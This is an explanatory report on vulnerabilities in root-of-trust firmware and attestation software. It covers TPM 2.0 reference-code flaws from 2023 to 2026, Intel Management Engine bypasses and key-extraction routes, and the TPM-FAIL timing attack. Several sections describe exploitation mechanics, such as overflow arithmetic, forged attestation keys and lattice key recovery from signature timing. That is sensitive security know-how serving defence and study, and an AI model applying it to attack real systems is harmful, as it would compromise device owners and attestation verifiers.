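# Implementation vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and attestation protocol software

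## What does a root of trust do, and where can its code fail?

A root of trust is the small part of a computer that the rest of the machine has to rely on without checking. It consists of some hardware and the firmware (built-in software) that runs on it. It holds secret keys, records which software the machine started, and signs reports of that record for someone outside the machine. Such a signed report is called an attestation. A cloud company can demand one before it puts customer data on a server. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the internet standards community's description of the subject, gives the example of a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only to devices that pass attestation. Some rules on AI chips may also come to rely on attestation.

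A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same string. A measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware or its settings. The holder of a private key can create a digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. An X.509 certificate is a signed document that binds a public key to an identity. Using certificates, a manufacturer can vouch for the keys of millions of chips while the customer stores only the manufacturer's public key.

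### One attestation from start to finish

For example, a network card in a cloud operator's server can have a root of trust in its main chip. The operator runs a verifier, the program that decides whether to accept the card.

1. The card powers on. Boot code in the chip's silicon reads a firmware image, checks the manufacturer's signature on it, hashes it, stores the hash and starts the image. Whoever can rewrite the card's flash memory chooses the bytes that this code has to read.
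2. Further firmware starts on the card's other processors. Before each piece runs, the code that loads it sends the root of trust a command containing the new piece's hash. These commands are outside input as well, since a compromised processor elsewhere on the chip could send malformed ones.
3. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the card with a request for measurements. Firmware on the card has to take this protocol message apart, whoever sent it.
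4. The root of trust signs the nonce together with the stored measurements. The card returns the measurements, the signature and a chain of certificates.
5. The verifier reads the certificates and checks that each has a valid signature from the one above it, up to a manufacturer's key that the operator stored beforehand. Now the danger runs the other way: the card may be the attacker, and the operator's code is reading whatever it sent.
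6. With the public key from the card's own certificate, the verifier checks the signature on the measurements. It also compares the returned nonce with the one it sent, which rules out a recording of some earlier, healthier answer.
7. The verifier looks for the measurements in its list of accepted firmware, which comes from the firmware's makers and is one more file that the verifier did not write. If everything matches, the operator's management software lets the card join the network.

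The nonce in step 6 proves that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measured values may be much older. If a card hashes its firmware at boot in March and answers a request in June, it gives a fresh signature over a three-month-old measurement.

### TPM, DICE, SPDM and Caliptra

Most of the failures in later sections occurred in implementations of a few standards.

The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a standard security component that stores keys and signs measurements. It can be a separate chip, a program running on a security processor inside the main processor (a firmware TPM), or plain software. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* specifies it, and a 2015 edition is also international standard ISO/IEC 11889. The TPM contains registers that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against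 Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for extending a register: hash the new data, append the result to the register's current value, hash the pair, and store the final hash in the register.

new value = H(old value ‖ H(data))

The final value depends on every entry and on their order. Malicious code that starts late in the boot can add its own entry, but it cannot remove the entry that an earlier stage made about it. But the TPM does not measure the boot software. Another component has to send it the hashes, so a TPM that works correctly will still sign a false record if the boot firmware supplied one.

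DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, works through the keys themselves. Each chip has a unique secret. At boot, hardware and the first code derive a second secret from it, and each stage then mixes its own secret with the hash of the next stage's code:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of next stage)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with data so that nobody can work backwards to the key. Each stage's secret yields a key pair, and the stage below signs a certificate for it that includes the measurement. Change one byte of the firmware and the chip ends up with a different key and a different certificate. (Real designs mix in more. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification adds the chip's security state, such as whether its debugging port is open.)

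The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry association DMTF, is a protocol that components of one machine use to authenticate each other and report measurements. One component, the Requester, sends requests, and another, the Responder, answers them. They first agree on a version, optional capabilities and cryptographic algorithms. The Requester then typically fetches the Responder's certificates, challenges it to prove that it holds the private key, and asks for measurements. The two can then set up an encrypted session. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, counted three mandatory pairs of messages in version 1.1 and fourteen optional ones, so an implementation has to handle many permitted message orders. Even the signature on the measurements is optional. Version 1.2.4 of DMTF's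 *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is more than 190 pages long. DMTF also publishes libspdm, an open-source reference implementation that vendors can build into products.

Caliptra is a complete root of trust, with both hardware design and firmware, for large data-centre processors, graphics chips and network chips. The Open Compute Project, an industry group where the design began, says security properties were previously inconsistent from chip to chip. Caliptra's source code is open, its firmware is written in Rust, and Microsoft introduced version 2.1 in October 2025 (Bryankel, 2025). CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the code, intends chip makers to adopt it without modification, so adopters would share the benefits of a good audit and the risk from any missed bug.

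The four can work together in a single server. A Caliptra block in each large chip derives that chip's keys by DICE. An SPDM Responder on the same chip responds to outside requests and uses Caliptra to sign its responses. The server's boot firmware acts as the Requester, checks each component and extends the results into the TPM, which signs the combined record for a remote verifier. De Freitas and colleagues built the boot-firmware half of this in an emulator, for PCIe and USB devices. On average, the checks added 13% to the instructions executed during firmware start-up and 8% to the processor cycles. The devices were also emulated, partly because manufacturers were still bringing SPDM-capable hardware to market.

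In this arrangement, the remote verifier receives only a record that the boot firmware checked the network card's certificates. It does not observe the check itself, so a mistake in the firmware's certificate code can make the final verdict wrong.

### The trusted computing base

A guarantee's trusted computing base is all the code and hardware whose failure would break that guarantee. Two guarantees on the same machine can have quite different trusted computing bases. For "this card runs firmware version 7", it includes the chip's boot code, the secret in its fuses (tiny one-time switches that the factory burns), the signing hardware, the firmware that handles measurements, the manufacturer's certificate-signing operation and the verifier's software. It does not include the cable between card and verifier, because somebody who tampers with the cable can block an attestation but cannot forge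 one.

The root of trust is at the bottom of this set, and nothing in the machine checks it. Each boot stage measures the next before starting it, so no earlier stage measures the first. If the first stage hashed itself, a tampered version could report the hash of the genuine one. An earlier stage added to check it would become the new first stage and have the same problem. By Birkholz and colleagues' definition, a component is in most cases a root of trust when it produces no evidence about itself and somebody, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it instead. A customer's confidence in that first code therefore rests on the manufacturer's word, any outside audits, and how hard the code is to alter.

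### Four kinds of error

The inputs in the walk-through were firmware images, commands, protocol messages, certificates, and the evidence and reference lists that reach the verifier. Code that handles them goes wrong in four main ways.

- A memory-safety error lets a program read or write memory outside the buffer it meant to use. Example: firmware copies a 300-byte request into a 256-byte buffer and overwrites whatever lies beyond.
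- A parsing error makes a program take the wrong meaning from a string of bytes. Example: a certificate reader skips a restriction it does not recognise, although the certificate marks that restriction as critical.
- A protocol-state error lets a message through at a moment when the rules forbid it. Example: a Requester treats a device as authenticated although the device never answered the challenge.
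- A cryptographic misuse applies a sound algorithm wrongly. Example: a device uses the same secret random number in two ECDSA signatures, and anyone who has both can compute its private key.

The categories overlap. When a parser misreads a length field, that is a parsing error, and it leads to a memory-safety error if the next line of code uses the length without checking it. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A memory-safe programming language prevents the 300-byte copy from overwriting adjacent memory but does not fix the missing challenge.

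Designers can also reduce how much parsing the code has to do. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra builds its certificates from fixed-length templates, so the chip needs no full X.509 parser or generator. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar recommendation for programs that act on a verifier's verdict, since a program that only forwards a device's evidence to the verifier doesn't need to parse it. Certificates still have to be parsed, and under SPDM the Requester does most of that work. In tests by Alves and colleagues, fetching and checking certificates took the Requester 17.4 milliseconds, while the Responder spent about 17 microseconds on its part.

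### Why a valid signature is not enough

A valid signature shows that something able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not how the bytes came to be there.

Suppose the network card boots genuine firmware that has a memory-safety error in the code that reads requests. The boot code hashes the image and stores the correct hash. If an attacker later uses the error to run their own code inside the firmware, the stored hash does not change, because nothing measures the firmware again. The signing hardware must still accept the firmware's signing requests, and the attacker now controls those requests, so every check in steps 5 to 7 can succeed.

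DICE protects against the replacement of firmware before boot, because changing the firmware changes its hash and therefore the key. It offers limited but useful protection against an attack on running firmware. In Caliptra, the first updatable stage signs a certificate for the main firmware containing its measurement, then withholds its own signing key from the main firmware. An attacker who takes over the main firmware can lie about the rest of the chip but cannot produce a new certificate that gives the main firmware a different version. A verifier can therefore still reject the card if that version is known to be faulty, but has no reason to do so until someone publishes the fault.

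### ROM, firmware and verifier

The severity of a flaw depends a good deal on where it sits. When the security firm NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra, it scoped the mask ROM separately from the first updatable code and the main firmware. The distinction that matters most for severity is between the mask ROM, which updates cannot change, and the code they can.

Mask ROM is boot code fixed in the silicon at the factory, so no update can replace it. A flaw in it affects every chip of that design. The vendor can correct the flaw only in chips not yet made, though a later boot stage may allow a workaround. An attacker who controls the ROM's execution also controls the first measurement, on which the later ones depend. Keeping the ROM small and limiting its input reduces the risk, but the ROM must still read some unauthenticated data. In the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, the ROM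 has to read the signature and public keys from an unsigned preamble before it can verify a firmware image. The preamble's specified fields total about 16,600 bytes. Before accepting a key, the ROM hashes the key descriptors in the preamble and compares the result with a value in the chip's fuses. The fixed field sizes leave less room for parsing errors, but the vendor could not patch any that remained in the ROM of existing chips.

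Updatable firmware is larger, does more, and will probably contain more errors. The vendor can fix them, but publishing a corrected image isn't enough, because the old image still has a valid signature and an attacker or the owner may reinstall it. Caliptra's ROM therefore rejects any image whose security version number is below a minimum stored in fuses, which the chip's maker or owner has to raise. A separate fuse disables this check, but the chip's certificate covers the state of that fuse, so a verifier that checks the certificate for it can detect the change. The verifier's operator also has to remove the old version from the list of accepted firmware, because an unpatched card will pass verification as long as that version is listed.

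No update helps if an attacker has already extracted the chip's unique secret, because the factory identity derived from it is permanent. As a safeguard, CHIPS Alliance provides two 16-byte fuse slots. A new owner can burn fresh random data into them to give the chip a second identity that the earlier attacker cannot derive.

The verifier's software runs on ordinary computers, and its operator can patch it like any other server program. But one verifier may check every machine in a data centre, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it does not need a flaw in any chip. If the verifier accepts a forged certificate chain, it will admit a device that contains no root of trust. The attacker does not always need a bug in the verifier's code either. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who can edit the verifier's acceptance rules or reference values has compromised the process just as thoroughly.

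## How did a two-byte error in the TPM 2.0 reference code reach so many products?

The Trusted Computing Group publishes the TPM 2.0 standard with a reference implementation in C. To avoid implementing the long specification from scratch, many vendors copy this code into their products, along with any errors it contains. DMTF's libspdm has the same role for SPDM.

In March 2023 the French security company Quarkslab described two errors, catalogued as CVE-2023-1017 and CVE-2023-1018, in a single function of this code, CryptParameterDecryption. Quarkslab became interested because Windows 11, released by Microsoft in 2021, requires a TPM 2.0. A virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one) therefore needs a TPM to run Windows 11, and virtualization software can supply one as a program. The researchers wanted to know whether someone inside a virtual machine could use this virtual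 TPM to break out into the host computer. Because the flaws were in the reference code, physical chips had them too.

### A two-byte length field

Programs send commands to a TPM, and some commands carry secrets, such as the password for a new key. Anyone watching the connection between the processor and a TPM chip could read these secrets if they were sent unencrypted. The standard therefore lets a program open a session with the TPM and encrypt the first parameter of a command under a key derived from that session. An encrypted parameter must begin with a length field, which is two bytes long in this code. Encryption covers only the data after this field and does not change the data's length.

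A command of this type has four parts:

1. a header;
2. handles, which are numbers that stand for the keys or other objects the command will use;
3. a session area, which says among other things whether the first parameter is in encrypted form;
4. a parameter area, which starts with the length field and the encrypted data.

The reference code treats whatever follows the session area as the parameter area. It checks that the session area is at least nine bytes long and fits inside the command, but not that anything comes after it. CryptParameterDecryption then overwrites each encrypted byte of the parameter with the decrypted one.

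CVE-2023-1018 occurs because the function reads the two-byte length field without checking that the command contains those bytes. If a command stops at the end of its session area, the function reads the next two bytes of memory instead.

CVE-2023-1017 is a missing subtraction after the function reads the length field. Suppose the parameter area has 100 bytes, two for the length field and 98 for data. After reading the length field, the function moves its pointer forward by two bytes but leaves the count of remaining bytes at 100 instead of 98.

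What the code checks: claimed length ≤ 100

What it should check: claimed length ≤ 100 − 2

A claimed length of 100 passes the check. Decryption starts at the third byte and runs for 100 bytes, so it ends at byte 102 and changes two bytes beyond the end of the command.

The reference code already had a function for reading such a field, UINT16_Unmarshal, and Quarkslab points out that CryptParameterDecryption should have used it. UINT16_Unmarshal checks that two bytes are available before reading them and lowers the count of remaining bytes, so calling it would have prevented both errors. The programmers instead used a macro that joins two bytes into a number without any checks.

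### Copies of copies

Quarkslab found the flawed function in revision 1.59 of the standard, the latest at the time, and OSV's *CVE-2023-1017* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists the older revisions 1.16 and 1.38. The function spread from the standard into products by several routes. IBM publishes a software TPM whose code it extracts automatically from the text of the standard, and Quarkslab found the errors in every IBM release back to at least March 2017. Google had said that the core of the virtual TPM in its cloud came from IBM's code. Both errors were also in Microsoft's open-source version, the virtual TPM in Microsoft's Hyper-V virtualization software, and the open-source library libtpms. Francisco Falcon, who found the flaws, said in the abstract of his Pass the SALT talk, *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code*, that QEMU and VirtualBox,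 two free virtualization programs, get their virtual TPMs from libtpms.

Quarkslab used a test program to demonstrate the flaws in Hyper-V on Windows 10, VMware Workstation, libtpms and a TPM chip made by Nuvoton. It inferred the flaws in Google's and Microsoft's clouds from the origin of their code. Amazon and Oracle had published too little about their virtual TPMs for Quarkslab to draw a similar inference.

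On hardware, the attempted two-byte overwrite made the chip stop recognising commands until someone hard-rebooted the computer. Nuvoton had told the researchers that current versions of its firmware were unaffected. It later published an advisory for its NPCT65x chip, and Lenovo published one for computers containing it.

Two other large makers of TPM chips, Infineon and STMicroelectronics, said that their products were unaffected. Infineon's statement to Quarkslab gave no reasons. STMicroelectronics' technical note *STSAFE-TPM* (2023) says that the company reviewed its code and tested its chips, and that its firmware checks the length of every parameter and stops the command before touching memory if a claimed length is too long. Some firmware versions then return a size error and carry on. Others return a failure code and enter a failure mode, but STMicroelectronics says that their memory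 stays intact. A vendor could therefore follow the standard and still avoid the bug by checking lengths itself.

### Why the damage depended on the buffer

All the affected products shared the flawed function, but the standard leaves each vendor to allocate the memory that holds an incoming command. The two out-of-bounds bytes therefore fall on something different in each product. Quarkslab compared three virtual TPMs, whose largest normal command is 4,096 bytes.

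- VMware Workstation had a buffer of 65,536 bytes. Two bytes past the end of a normal command are still inside it, in space that nothing else uses.
- Hyper-V kept commands in a fixed variable of exactly 4,096 bytes. With a command of full length, the stray bytes land on whatever the compiler placed next to that variable.
- SWTPM, the program that turns libtpms into a virtual TPM, requested 4,104 bytes from the heap, a pool of memory that a program divides up as it runs. What lies next to the buffer depends on what else the program has requested.

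The result of the out-of-bounds read also varied by product. VMware did not clear its buffer between commands, so the function could read two bytes left over from the previous command. Hyper-V filled the unused part of its buffer with zeros, so the function read zeros.

The published code supports only a weaker claim than the warning in NVD's *CVE-2023-1018 Detail* (2023), from the US government's vulnerability database, that an attacker could use this error to read sensitive data stored in the TPM. If the parameter area is empty, the function compares the number it read with a remaining length of zero and returns an error if the number is larger. The sender may learn whether the two bytes were zero, but the function does not send them back.

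### How serious was it?

The overwrite was the more dangerous of the two flaws. CERT/CC, which helps researchers and vendors handle flaws found in many products at once, described the worst case in *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption*. A local attacker might crash the TPM or run their own code inside it, where the rest of the machine may be unable to detect them. The flaw's severity score in OSV is 7.8 out of 10.

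Microsoft rated the impact on the TPMs in its Azure servers as low. It told Quarkslab that the overwrite was only two bytes and that its team had found no consistent and easy way to use it to gain privileges or run code. The flaws were described as not exploitable in an entry in the bug tracker for Chromium, Google's open-source browser and operating system project.

Quarkslab replied that in 2022 its researchers Damiano Melotti and Maxime Rossi Bellom had run their own code on Titan M, Google's security chip, by overwriting a single byte with the value 1. The example shows that an overwrite of two bytes or fewer can matter. It does not show that Microsoft was wrong about Azure, because Titan M runs different firmware with different data next to its buffers. Quarkslab did not report running code on any TPM through the 2023 flaw, though Microsoft's statement does not rule out a difficult or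 unreliable method of doing so. The public evidence establishes memory corruption in several products and a hang in at least one chip, but not that anyone could take over a TPM.

Outsiders could not tell whether most hardware TPMs had the flaw. A researcher can attach a debugger to a virtual TPM and watch its memory change, but a TPM chip has no debugging interface, and the few firmware updates that Quarkslab tried to analyse were encrypted. A chip's response to a malformed command is also poor evidence. If the chip stops working normally, it may have corrupted its memory, or it may have rejected the command and shut itself down safely, as some STMicroelectronics chips did. If it keeps working, it may still have overwritten two bytes that nothing used. Buyers therefore had to rely on the vendor's statement.

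CERT/CC also advised operators with high security needs to use remote attestation to detect changes to their devices. Attestation can reveal altered boot software, but it is weak protection against this flaw because the TPM that signs the attestation may itself be running the attacker's code.

### The 2025 flaw in CryptHmacSign

The Trusted Computing Group corrected CryptParameterDecryption in 2023, and in June 2025 it disclosed CVE-2025-2884, another out-of-bounds read in the same source file. The flaw is in CryptHmacSign, which signs data with an HMAC key, a secret that the signer and the checker share. The function did not check that the signature scheme named in a command suited the key, so a command could pair an HMAC key with an RSA scheme, which requires a key pair, and cause the function to read past its buffer. According to the group's advisory, user-mode applications can trigger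 the flaw by sending malicious commands to an affected TPM.

Again, the effect varied by product. libtpms, where the flaw is tracked separately as CVE-2025-49133, detects the illegal access and aborts. This can leave a virtual machine without its TPM, according to Rapid7, a security company that republishes the CVE catalogue's text. CVE Program's *Libtpms contains a possible out-of-bound access and abort* (2025) rates the effect on availability as high and on confidentiality as none. Intel's *TPM 2.0* (2025) likewise describes only a temporary denial of service. AMD thought its firmware TPM might also reveal stored data, according to a notice relayed by the server maker MiTAC Computing.

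Infineon, which had been unaffected in 2023, was on the list this time. It said in CERT/CC's record that the flaw may affect older firmware in several of its TPM chips, and that updates were available. Its denial in 2023 may well have been right, but it applied to only one function, and the firmware could still have shared other code with the reference code.

Fixes and notices came out at different times. Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025) dates the Windows fix to 14 October 2025, four months after the disclosure. By April 2026, CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2884* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry with later additions, also listed Siemens's SIMATIC CN 4100, an industrial product.

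### The 2026 flaws and forged attestations

Two more flaws, both reported by researchers at Intel, became public on 11 August 2026. They bear more directly on attestation and concern how a TPM proves that a key belongs to it. Each TPM has an endorsement key, which identifies it, and signs measurements with a separate attestation key. Before a verifier trusts the attestation key, a certificate authority (a service that issues certificates) has to confirm that the key is inside a genuine TPM.

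CVE-2026-6726 breaks that step. The reference code kept keys and unfinished hash calculations in the same area of memory. When it released a key, it left the key's name behind, and a hash calculation that later used the same slot could end up with that name. The command that certifies keys did not check that the slot held a key. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that an attacker could obtain a certificate for a false TPM key and use it to falsify attestations. The attacker would hold the private half of that key outside the TPM and could sign any measurements, and the verifier would see a valid certificate.

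The attacker does not need to run code inside the TPM, and what lies next to a buffer makes little difference. Unlike in 2023, products that copied this logic unchanged therefore have much the same weakness. The attacker does need elevated privileges on the machine, but this is less reassuring than it would be for many other flaws, because remote attestation is often used when the verifier does not trust the machine's operating system or its administrator.

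CVE-2026-6727 is a timing flaw in RSA decryption. A certificate authority can send a secret to a TPM by padding it with a method called OAEP and encrypting it with RSA. The TPM decrypts the message and checks the padding, and in the reference code the time this took depended on secret data. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) says that an attacker who sends many decryption requests and times the replies can recover the message, including one meant to confirm an attestation key. Both flaws affect all revisions of the reference code up to version 184, from 2025.

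The timing attack needs about one decryption for each bit recovered, so a verifier can defend itself with a deadline. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) works through an example in which the fastest affected TPM takes 100 milliseconds per decryption:

100 seconds ÷ 0.1 seconds = 1,000 decryptions

A 2,048-bit RSA message would need about twice as many. The better remedy is to replace RSA endorsement keys with elliptic-curve ones, which the Trusted Computing Group has required PC TPMs to support since 2015.

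Certificate authorities can also defend against the slot-reuse flaw before any TPM is updated. They can use a different certification procedure, in which the TPM produces a statement containing two forms of the key's name. The two forms match only if the key came from outside the TPM, and a correct TPM never certifies such a key, so the authority can reject any statement in which they match.

The libtpms maintainer told CERT/CC that the project had already removed the slot-reuse flaw years earlier with its patch for CVE-2021-3746. The project had treated that problem as specific to libtpms, and the reference code kept the error until 2026. Normal builds of libtpms were also not affected by the timing flaw, because they use the cryptographic library OpenSSL for RSA instead of the reference code's own routines.

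CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), last revised on 12 August, lists AMD and Intel as affected, four organisations as not affected, and the other 31 as "unknown". Most of those 31 had given no statement. The responses from four suppliers show that whether a supplier is affected by one flaw is a poor guide to whether it is affected by the next.

| Supplier | 2023 flaws | 2025 flaw | 2026 flaws |
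|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Unaffected | Some older firmware possibly affected | No statement |
| STMicroelectronics | Unaffected | Said the flaw does not apply | Referred readers to its website |
| libtpms | Affected | Affected; virtual TPM aborts | Slot flaw fixed earlier; timing flaw absent from normal builds |
| Microsoft | Hyper-V affected | Windows affected | No statement |

### Has the maintenance changed?

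The Trusted Computing Group now has an established process for handling vulnerability reports. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* assigns a dedicated response team to coordinate repairs and disclosure, and the 2026 advisories contain detailed advice for verifiers as well as chip makers.

The Trusted Computing Group's way of repairing the code has changed less. Its *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) lists corrections to revision 1.59 one function at a time: RSA padding in November 2020, CryptParameterDecryption in January 2023, CryptHmacSign in June 2025, and the two latest flaws in February 2026. In August 2026, vendors had to consult separate errata for five revisions of the standard, going back to 1.16. A vendor that copied the code years ago has to find the right correction and fit it into its own version.

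In its extended guidance, the Trusted Computing Group calls the patches for the timing flaw "best-effort minimal fixes" and says that a future version of the reference code may hand all cryptographic operations to a library such as OpenSSL, much as libtpms already does for RSA. That change would not remove every kind of error described here, because a TPM would still need its own code for handling lengths before decryption, where the 2023 errors occurred, and for storing keys, where the slot-reuse error occurred.

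A corrected reference implementation also doesn't protect a chip until its owner installs new firmware. The Trusted Computing Group notes that TPM updates are infrequent and usually need work from both the TPM vendor and the computer maker. Some TPMs may also allow a return to an older, vulnerable version, so the group advises operators to repeat their checks rather than trust a TPM permanently after one update. Version 184 of the standard added an optional feature called firmware-limited keys. As in DICE, the key changes when the firmware changes, and an earlier stage, such as the TPM's bootloader, certifies the new key. If a TPM supports this feature, a verifier can confirm which firmware it is running without relying on that firmware to identify itself correctly.

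## What has gone wrong in Intel's Management Engine?

On many Intel computers, the TPM is a program that runs inside the Management Engine, a small computer in the chipset (the chip that connects the main processor to storage, network and other devices). The engine has its own processor and memory and runs a modified MINIX operating system. *How To Hack A Turned Off Computer* (Goryachy, 2017) reports that the engine works even while the main processor is off. Intel now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME). AMD's processors have a counterpart.

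Hasarfaty (2019), in *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine*, called the engine the platform's root of trust. Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues (2022), in *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security Technical White Paper*, list its main jobs:

- It runs Intel's firmware TPM.
- It supports Boot Guard, which checks that the boot firmware comes from the computer's maker.
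- It checks and loads firmware for other parts of the chipset and processor, such as power management and audio.
- On business machines it runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets an administrator control the computer over a network when its operating system isn't running.
- It protects the keys for copy-protected video.

The engine can reach the network and, through direct memory access, the computer's main memory. Intel (2020) says that its processors' VT-d feature, if configured correctly, stops a compromised engine from misusing that memory access.

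### A login check that the client could shorten

On 1 May 2017 Intel disclosed CVE-2017-5689, a login bypass in AMT. Intel (2017) rated it critical and listed firmware versions 6.x to 11.6 as affected. To log in, an administrator's client program sends a response computed from the password, and the engine compares that response with the correct one. The engine compared only as many characters as the client sent, so the client controlled how many characters had to match.

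According to CIRCL's *CVE-2017-5689 (GCVE-0-2017-5689)* (2017), an attacker on the network with no account could take over a machine whose owner had set up remote management, and an ordinary user of a machine could gain privileges by setting up the feature. CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service* reports that Intel said consumer PCs were unaffected.

The attacker gained an administrator's tools, which on AMT include keyboard and screen control, remote power control and the ability to attach a remote disk. The CERT Coordination Center's *Intel Active Management Technology (AMT) does not properly enforce access control* (2017) warned that attackers might run their own code on the system. This is plausible because those tools are enough to boot a computer from other software, but it gives an attacker less than running code inside the engine, where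 the TPM's keys are.

Intel fixed the check in new firmware, but computer makers had to deliver that firmware to their customers. A February 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reproduced by CIRCL, still marked exploitation as active.

### The 2017 overflows and the replacement of keys

Later in 2017, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies showed that they could run their own code inside version 11 of the engine. Buffer overflows, a type of memory-safety error, made the attack possible, and it required local access to the machine. Positive Technologies later wrote that the attack gave access to most of the data and processes on the device. Intel's advisory INTEL-SA-00086 covers this work and related flaws.

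Gehler and colleagues explain that one such error could do so much damage in older versions because of what an attacker could do after taking over BringUp, a module that runs early in the boot. The attacker could start processes with any privileges and read stored secrets, including the TPM's endorsement key and the private key for Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel's own attestation scheme. From version 12 on, BringUp can no longer create processes or reach those keys.

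Corrected firmware cannot make a stolen key secret again, so Intel also had to replace keys. Each chipset has a unique secret, the chipset key. At every start, code in the engine's mask ROM derives other keys from it:

derived key = HMAC(chipset key, fixed label, firmware security version)

Intel used this derivation to recover from the 2017 flaws:

1. Intel issues corrected firmware with a higher security version.
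2. On the next start, the ROM derives a new provisioning key, which the old firmware never had.
3. Intel's server sends a new EPID key that only firmware with the new provisioning key can retrieve.
4. Intel revokes the old EPID key, and verifiers that check the revocation list stop accepting it.

An attacker who knows the chipset key can compute the derived keys for every version, including future ones. The procedure therefore works only if the chipset key has stayed secret.

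### An open gate in the ROM

CVE-2019-0090 put the chipset key at risk. Several other chipset components can read and write the engine's memory directly, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU controls this access. On older chips, the IOMMU allowed access by default when the engine came out of reset, until the ROM restricted it several hundred microseconds later. In that interval, another component could read the engine's memory or interfere with the running ROM.

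Intel included the flaw in a batch of advisories on 14 May 2019, with a general warning that users might escalate privileges, obtain information or cause a denial of service. An external partner of Intel had reported it before Positive Technologies did, according to TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn*. The flaw caused alarm in March 2020, when Positive Technologies published its assessment in *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*. The company said that a local attacker could extract the chipset key, decrypt the machine's data and forge its EPID attestation, that nobody could detect the theft, and that no firmware update could fix the flaw.

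According to the researchers' blog post, quoted on the news site LWN.net in *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020), the chip's fuses hold the chipset key in encrypted form, and an attacker would also need the hardware key that decrypts it. All chips of one generation share that hardware key.

Intel replied with a white paper in April 2020, conceding that an attacker might take control of the ROM's execution and obtain the chipset key, the EPID key and the TPM's endorsement key. But Intel stressed that the attacker first had to control a component with access to the engine's memory, such as the chip that handles sensors, and run code on it at the moment the engine restarted. The researchers had used a machine whose maker had not completed "End of Manufacturing", the final step that locks its settings.

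However, Gehler and colleagues say that Intel later redesigned the step so that fewer computer makers would miss it before shipping, which implies that some did.

Intel could not change the ROM in existing chips, so its new firmware for one affected generation blocks the transfers elsewhere in the chipset before the engine sleeps or resets, and unblocks them once the gate is closed. Ermolov told TechTarget that Intel had closed one route and that people would soon find others. By June 2020 Intel's white paper also included CVE-2020-0566, a route through the USB debugging connection on two generations of low-power chips. The gate is closed from the start only on newer hardware, beginning with the Ice Lake and Comet Lake generations.

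The 2020 announcement about extracting a chipset key was ahead of the evidence, though later findings support the main concern it raised. According to Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, the researchers used CVE-2019-0090 to read out the ROM, but the attack depended on such precise timing that they never built a working demonstration that read the fuses. They later found a separate hardware flaw that exposed the shared decryption key. To read the encrypted fuses, they turned to CVE-2021-0146, which involves disturbing the chip's supply voltage and works on the Apollo Lake generation.

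Even with the shared key, an attacker must read the individual fuses of each chip to unlock it. But a single chip may be enough to forge attestations. EPID is an anonymous scheme, so a verifier learns only that some member of a large group signed. Intel can revoke one member if it has the stolen key or a signature known to have been made with it. Otherwise, it can only revoke the whole group, including uncompromised machines.

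### TPM-FAIL: keys leaked through timing

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could steal some keys from the engine's firmware TPM by requesting signatures and timing them, without using any of these routes into the engine.

An ECDSA signature on a message m consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer picks a fresh secret number k for each signature, computes r from k, and then computes s with the private key d:

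s = k⁻¹(H(m) + d·r) mod n

Here n is a fixed 256-bit number, and H(m) is the hash of the message. Everything except k and d is public, so anyone who learns a single k can solve for d. The researchers learned only which values of k began with zeros.

To compute r, the TPM multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by k. Intel's code appeared to process k four bits at a time and skip any leading groups of zeros, so it produced a signature slightly faster when k began with four zero bits. The STMicroelectronics TPM chip seemed to skip leading zeros one bit at a time, which also made signing slightly faster when k began with zeros.

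Each fast signature gives the attacker an equation linking d to an unusually small k. A wrong guess for d would almost never make dozens of these k values small at once. A mathematical method called lattice reduction finds the right d without trying each possibility, and in these attacks it took between a few seconds and about a minute.

The team tested five computers with Intel's firmware TPM and three with separate TPM chips, from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton. They modified the Linux driver to read the main processor's cycle counter just before and just after each TPM operation. They first loaded known keys so they could calculate each k and compare it with the signing time. Then they repeated the attack on keys the TPMs had generated internally, and checked each recovered private key against its public key.

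The attack recovered Intel's key 92% of the time from 78 fast signatures whose k began with four zero bits. One k in 16 begins this way, so the attacker needs to collect about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures in total. Using only signatures with eight leading zero bits reduces the number needed to 34, but only one k in 256 qualifies, so the total rises to about 8,700.

| Attacker's position | TPM | Signature scheme | Signatures | Published time |
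|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator | Intel firmware TPM | ECSchnorr | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Administrator | STMicroelectronics chip | ECDSA | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
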